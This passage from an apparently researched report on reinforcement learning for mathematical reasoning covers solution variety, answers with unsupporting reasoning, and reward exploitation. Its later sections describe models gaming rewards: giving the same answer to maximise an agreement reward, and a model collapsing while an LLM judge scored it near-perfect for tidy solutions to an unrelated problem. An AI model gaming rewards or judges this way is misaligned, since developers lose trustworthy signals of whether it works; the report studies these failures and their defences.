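| AIME 2024 | 30.8% | 35.8% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 77.4% | 79.3% |
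| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 68.1% |

The average gain was 2.8 percentage points. On a single attempt, the two models did about equally well overall. The largest gain was on AIME, but it amounts to only one or two of the test's 30 problems.

Most of the benefit on MATH-500 came from choosing problems whose solutions varied. Three random solutions for each of 100 random problems gave 77.2%, no better than one solution per problem. Choosing solutions that differed from each other, still for random problems, raised this to only 77.4%, while choosing problems with varied solutions and picking among those solutions at random raised it to 78.4%. Doing both gave 79.3%. Simply adding more solutions didn't help much, and with the total fixed at 300 examples, five solutions per problem did slightly worse than three.

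The advantage persisted after both models underwent further reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the model that had started with varied solutions solved 82.1% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 79.1% for the other. With a single attempt, it solved 61.2%, compared with 56.7%.

Ju and colleagues had no correct answers for the training problems, so they checked only that the solutions were complete. A solution can be very different from the others because it is wrong, and the distance measure cannot detect the error.

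### Variety in unsupported reasoning

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that variety can be misleading for a related reason. They trained Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning on as few as eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. By then, Llama had gained 11 percentage points on the separate MATH-500 test and Qwen 30.

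Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety did not explain Llama's weaker result. But a judge found that many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. Rahman and colleagues call such support faithfulness, but it is closer to what this report calls validity and coherence. When they measured variety only among responses whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama was no longer more varied than Qwen.

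They then trained a Llama base model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning. This increased the share of responses whose reasoning supported the answer, and the model improved more on new problems. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect when the model had eight problems to learn from. The comparison is evidence that better reasoning contributed to the improvement, but the longer examples may also have taught the model other useful habits. Developers who want to preserve different routes should count only those whose reasoning passes a check.

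### Rewards that a model can exploit

Removing the reference from the reward avoids a bias towards one route. But reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring outputs, and Deutsch and colleagues warned that this kind of search would expose the flaws of a reference-free metric.

Rahman and colleagues tested two rewards that need no reference: the model's confidence in its own output, and agreement with the most common answer among its own attempts. The confidence reward made performance collapse in every setting. The agreement reward helped only the models that specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A model can exploit the agreement reward by always giving the same answer, which guarantees full agreement whether or not the answer is right.

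Even an answer key with errors was safer. In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most of the models did nearly as well as with a clean key.

The PAPO experiment shows how a model can exploit a judge. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 from GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps, then stalled as the responses grew longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average mark climbed towards 1.

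On one number theory problem, three responses from the collapsed model began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors, solved it correctly and gave 2 as the answer. The judge apparently rewarded a tidy solution even though it solved a different problem.

The judge's reference solutions did not prevent this, but checking the final answer separately worked better. Tan and colleagues multiplied the judge's mark by 1 if the answer was correct and by 0 if it was wrong. This prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, almost the same as the 46.3% from rewarding correct answers alone. Accuracy reached 51.3% with PAPO, which keeps the two signals apart. The answer check distinguishes right from wrong, and the judge compares quality only among responses with correct answers.

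*H²R* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a similar check. Its reward for mathematical reasoning is zero if the final answer is wrong, however good the steps look. Without this rule, 34.2% of the incorrect responses received high marks for their reasoning, and accuracy was 39.1% instead of 45.7%. The two accuracies are consistent with a test of only 46 questions, in which case they would differ by three questions.

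An answer check cannot stop every kind of exploitation, since it still passes chains like D. It also doesn't work for proofs without a short final answer, which would need a proof checker.

Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the danger either. The PAPO judge gave the same mark as the majority of three human raters on 91.2% of 500 responses from the untrained Qwen model, but that model had not yet learned to exploit the judge. Developers who use a judge as a reward therefore need to repeat the comparison with human marks during training, using the model's current responses.
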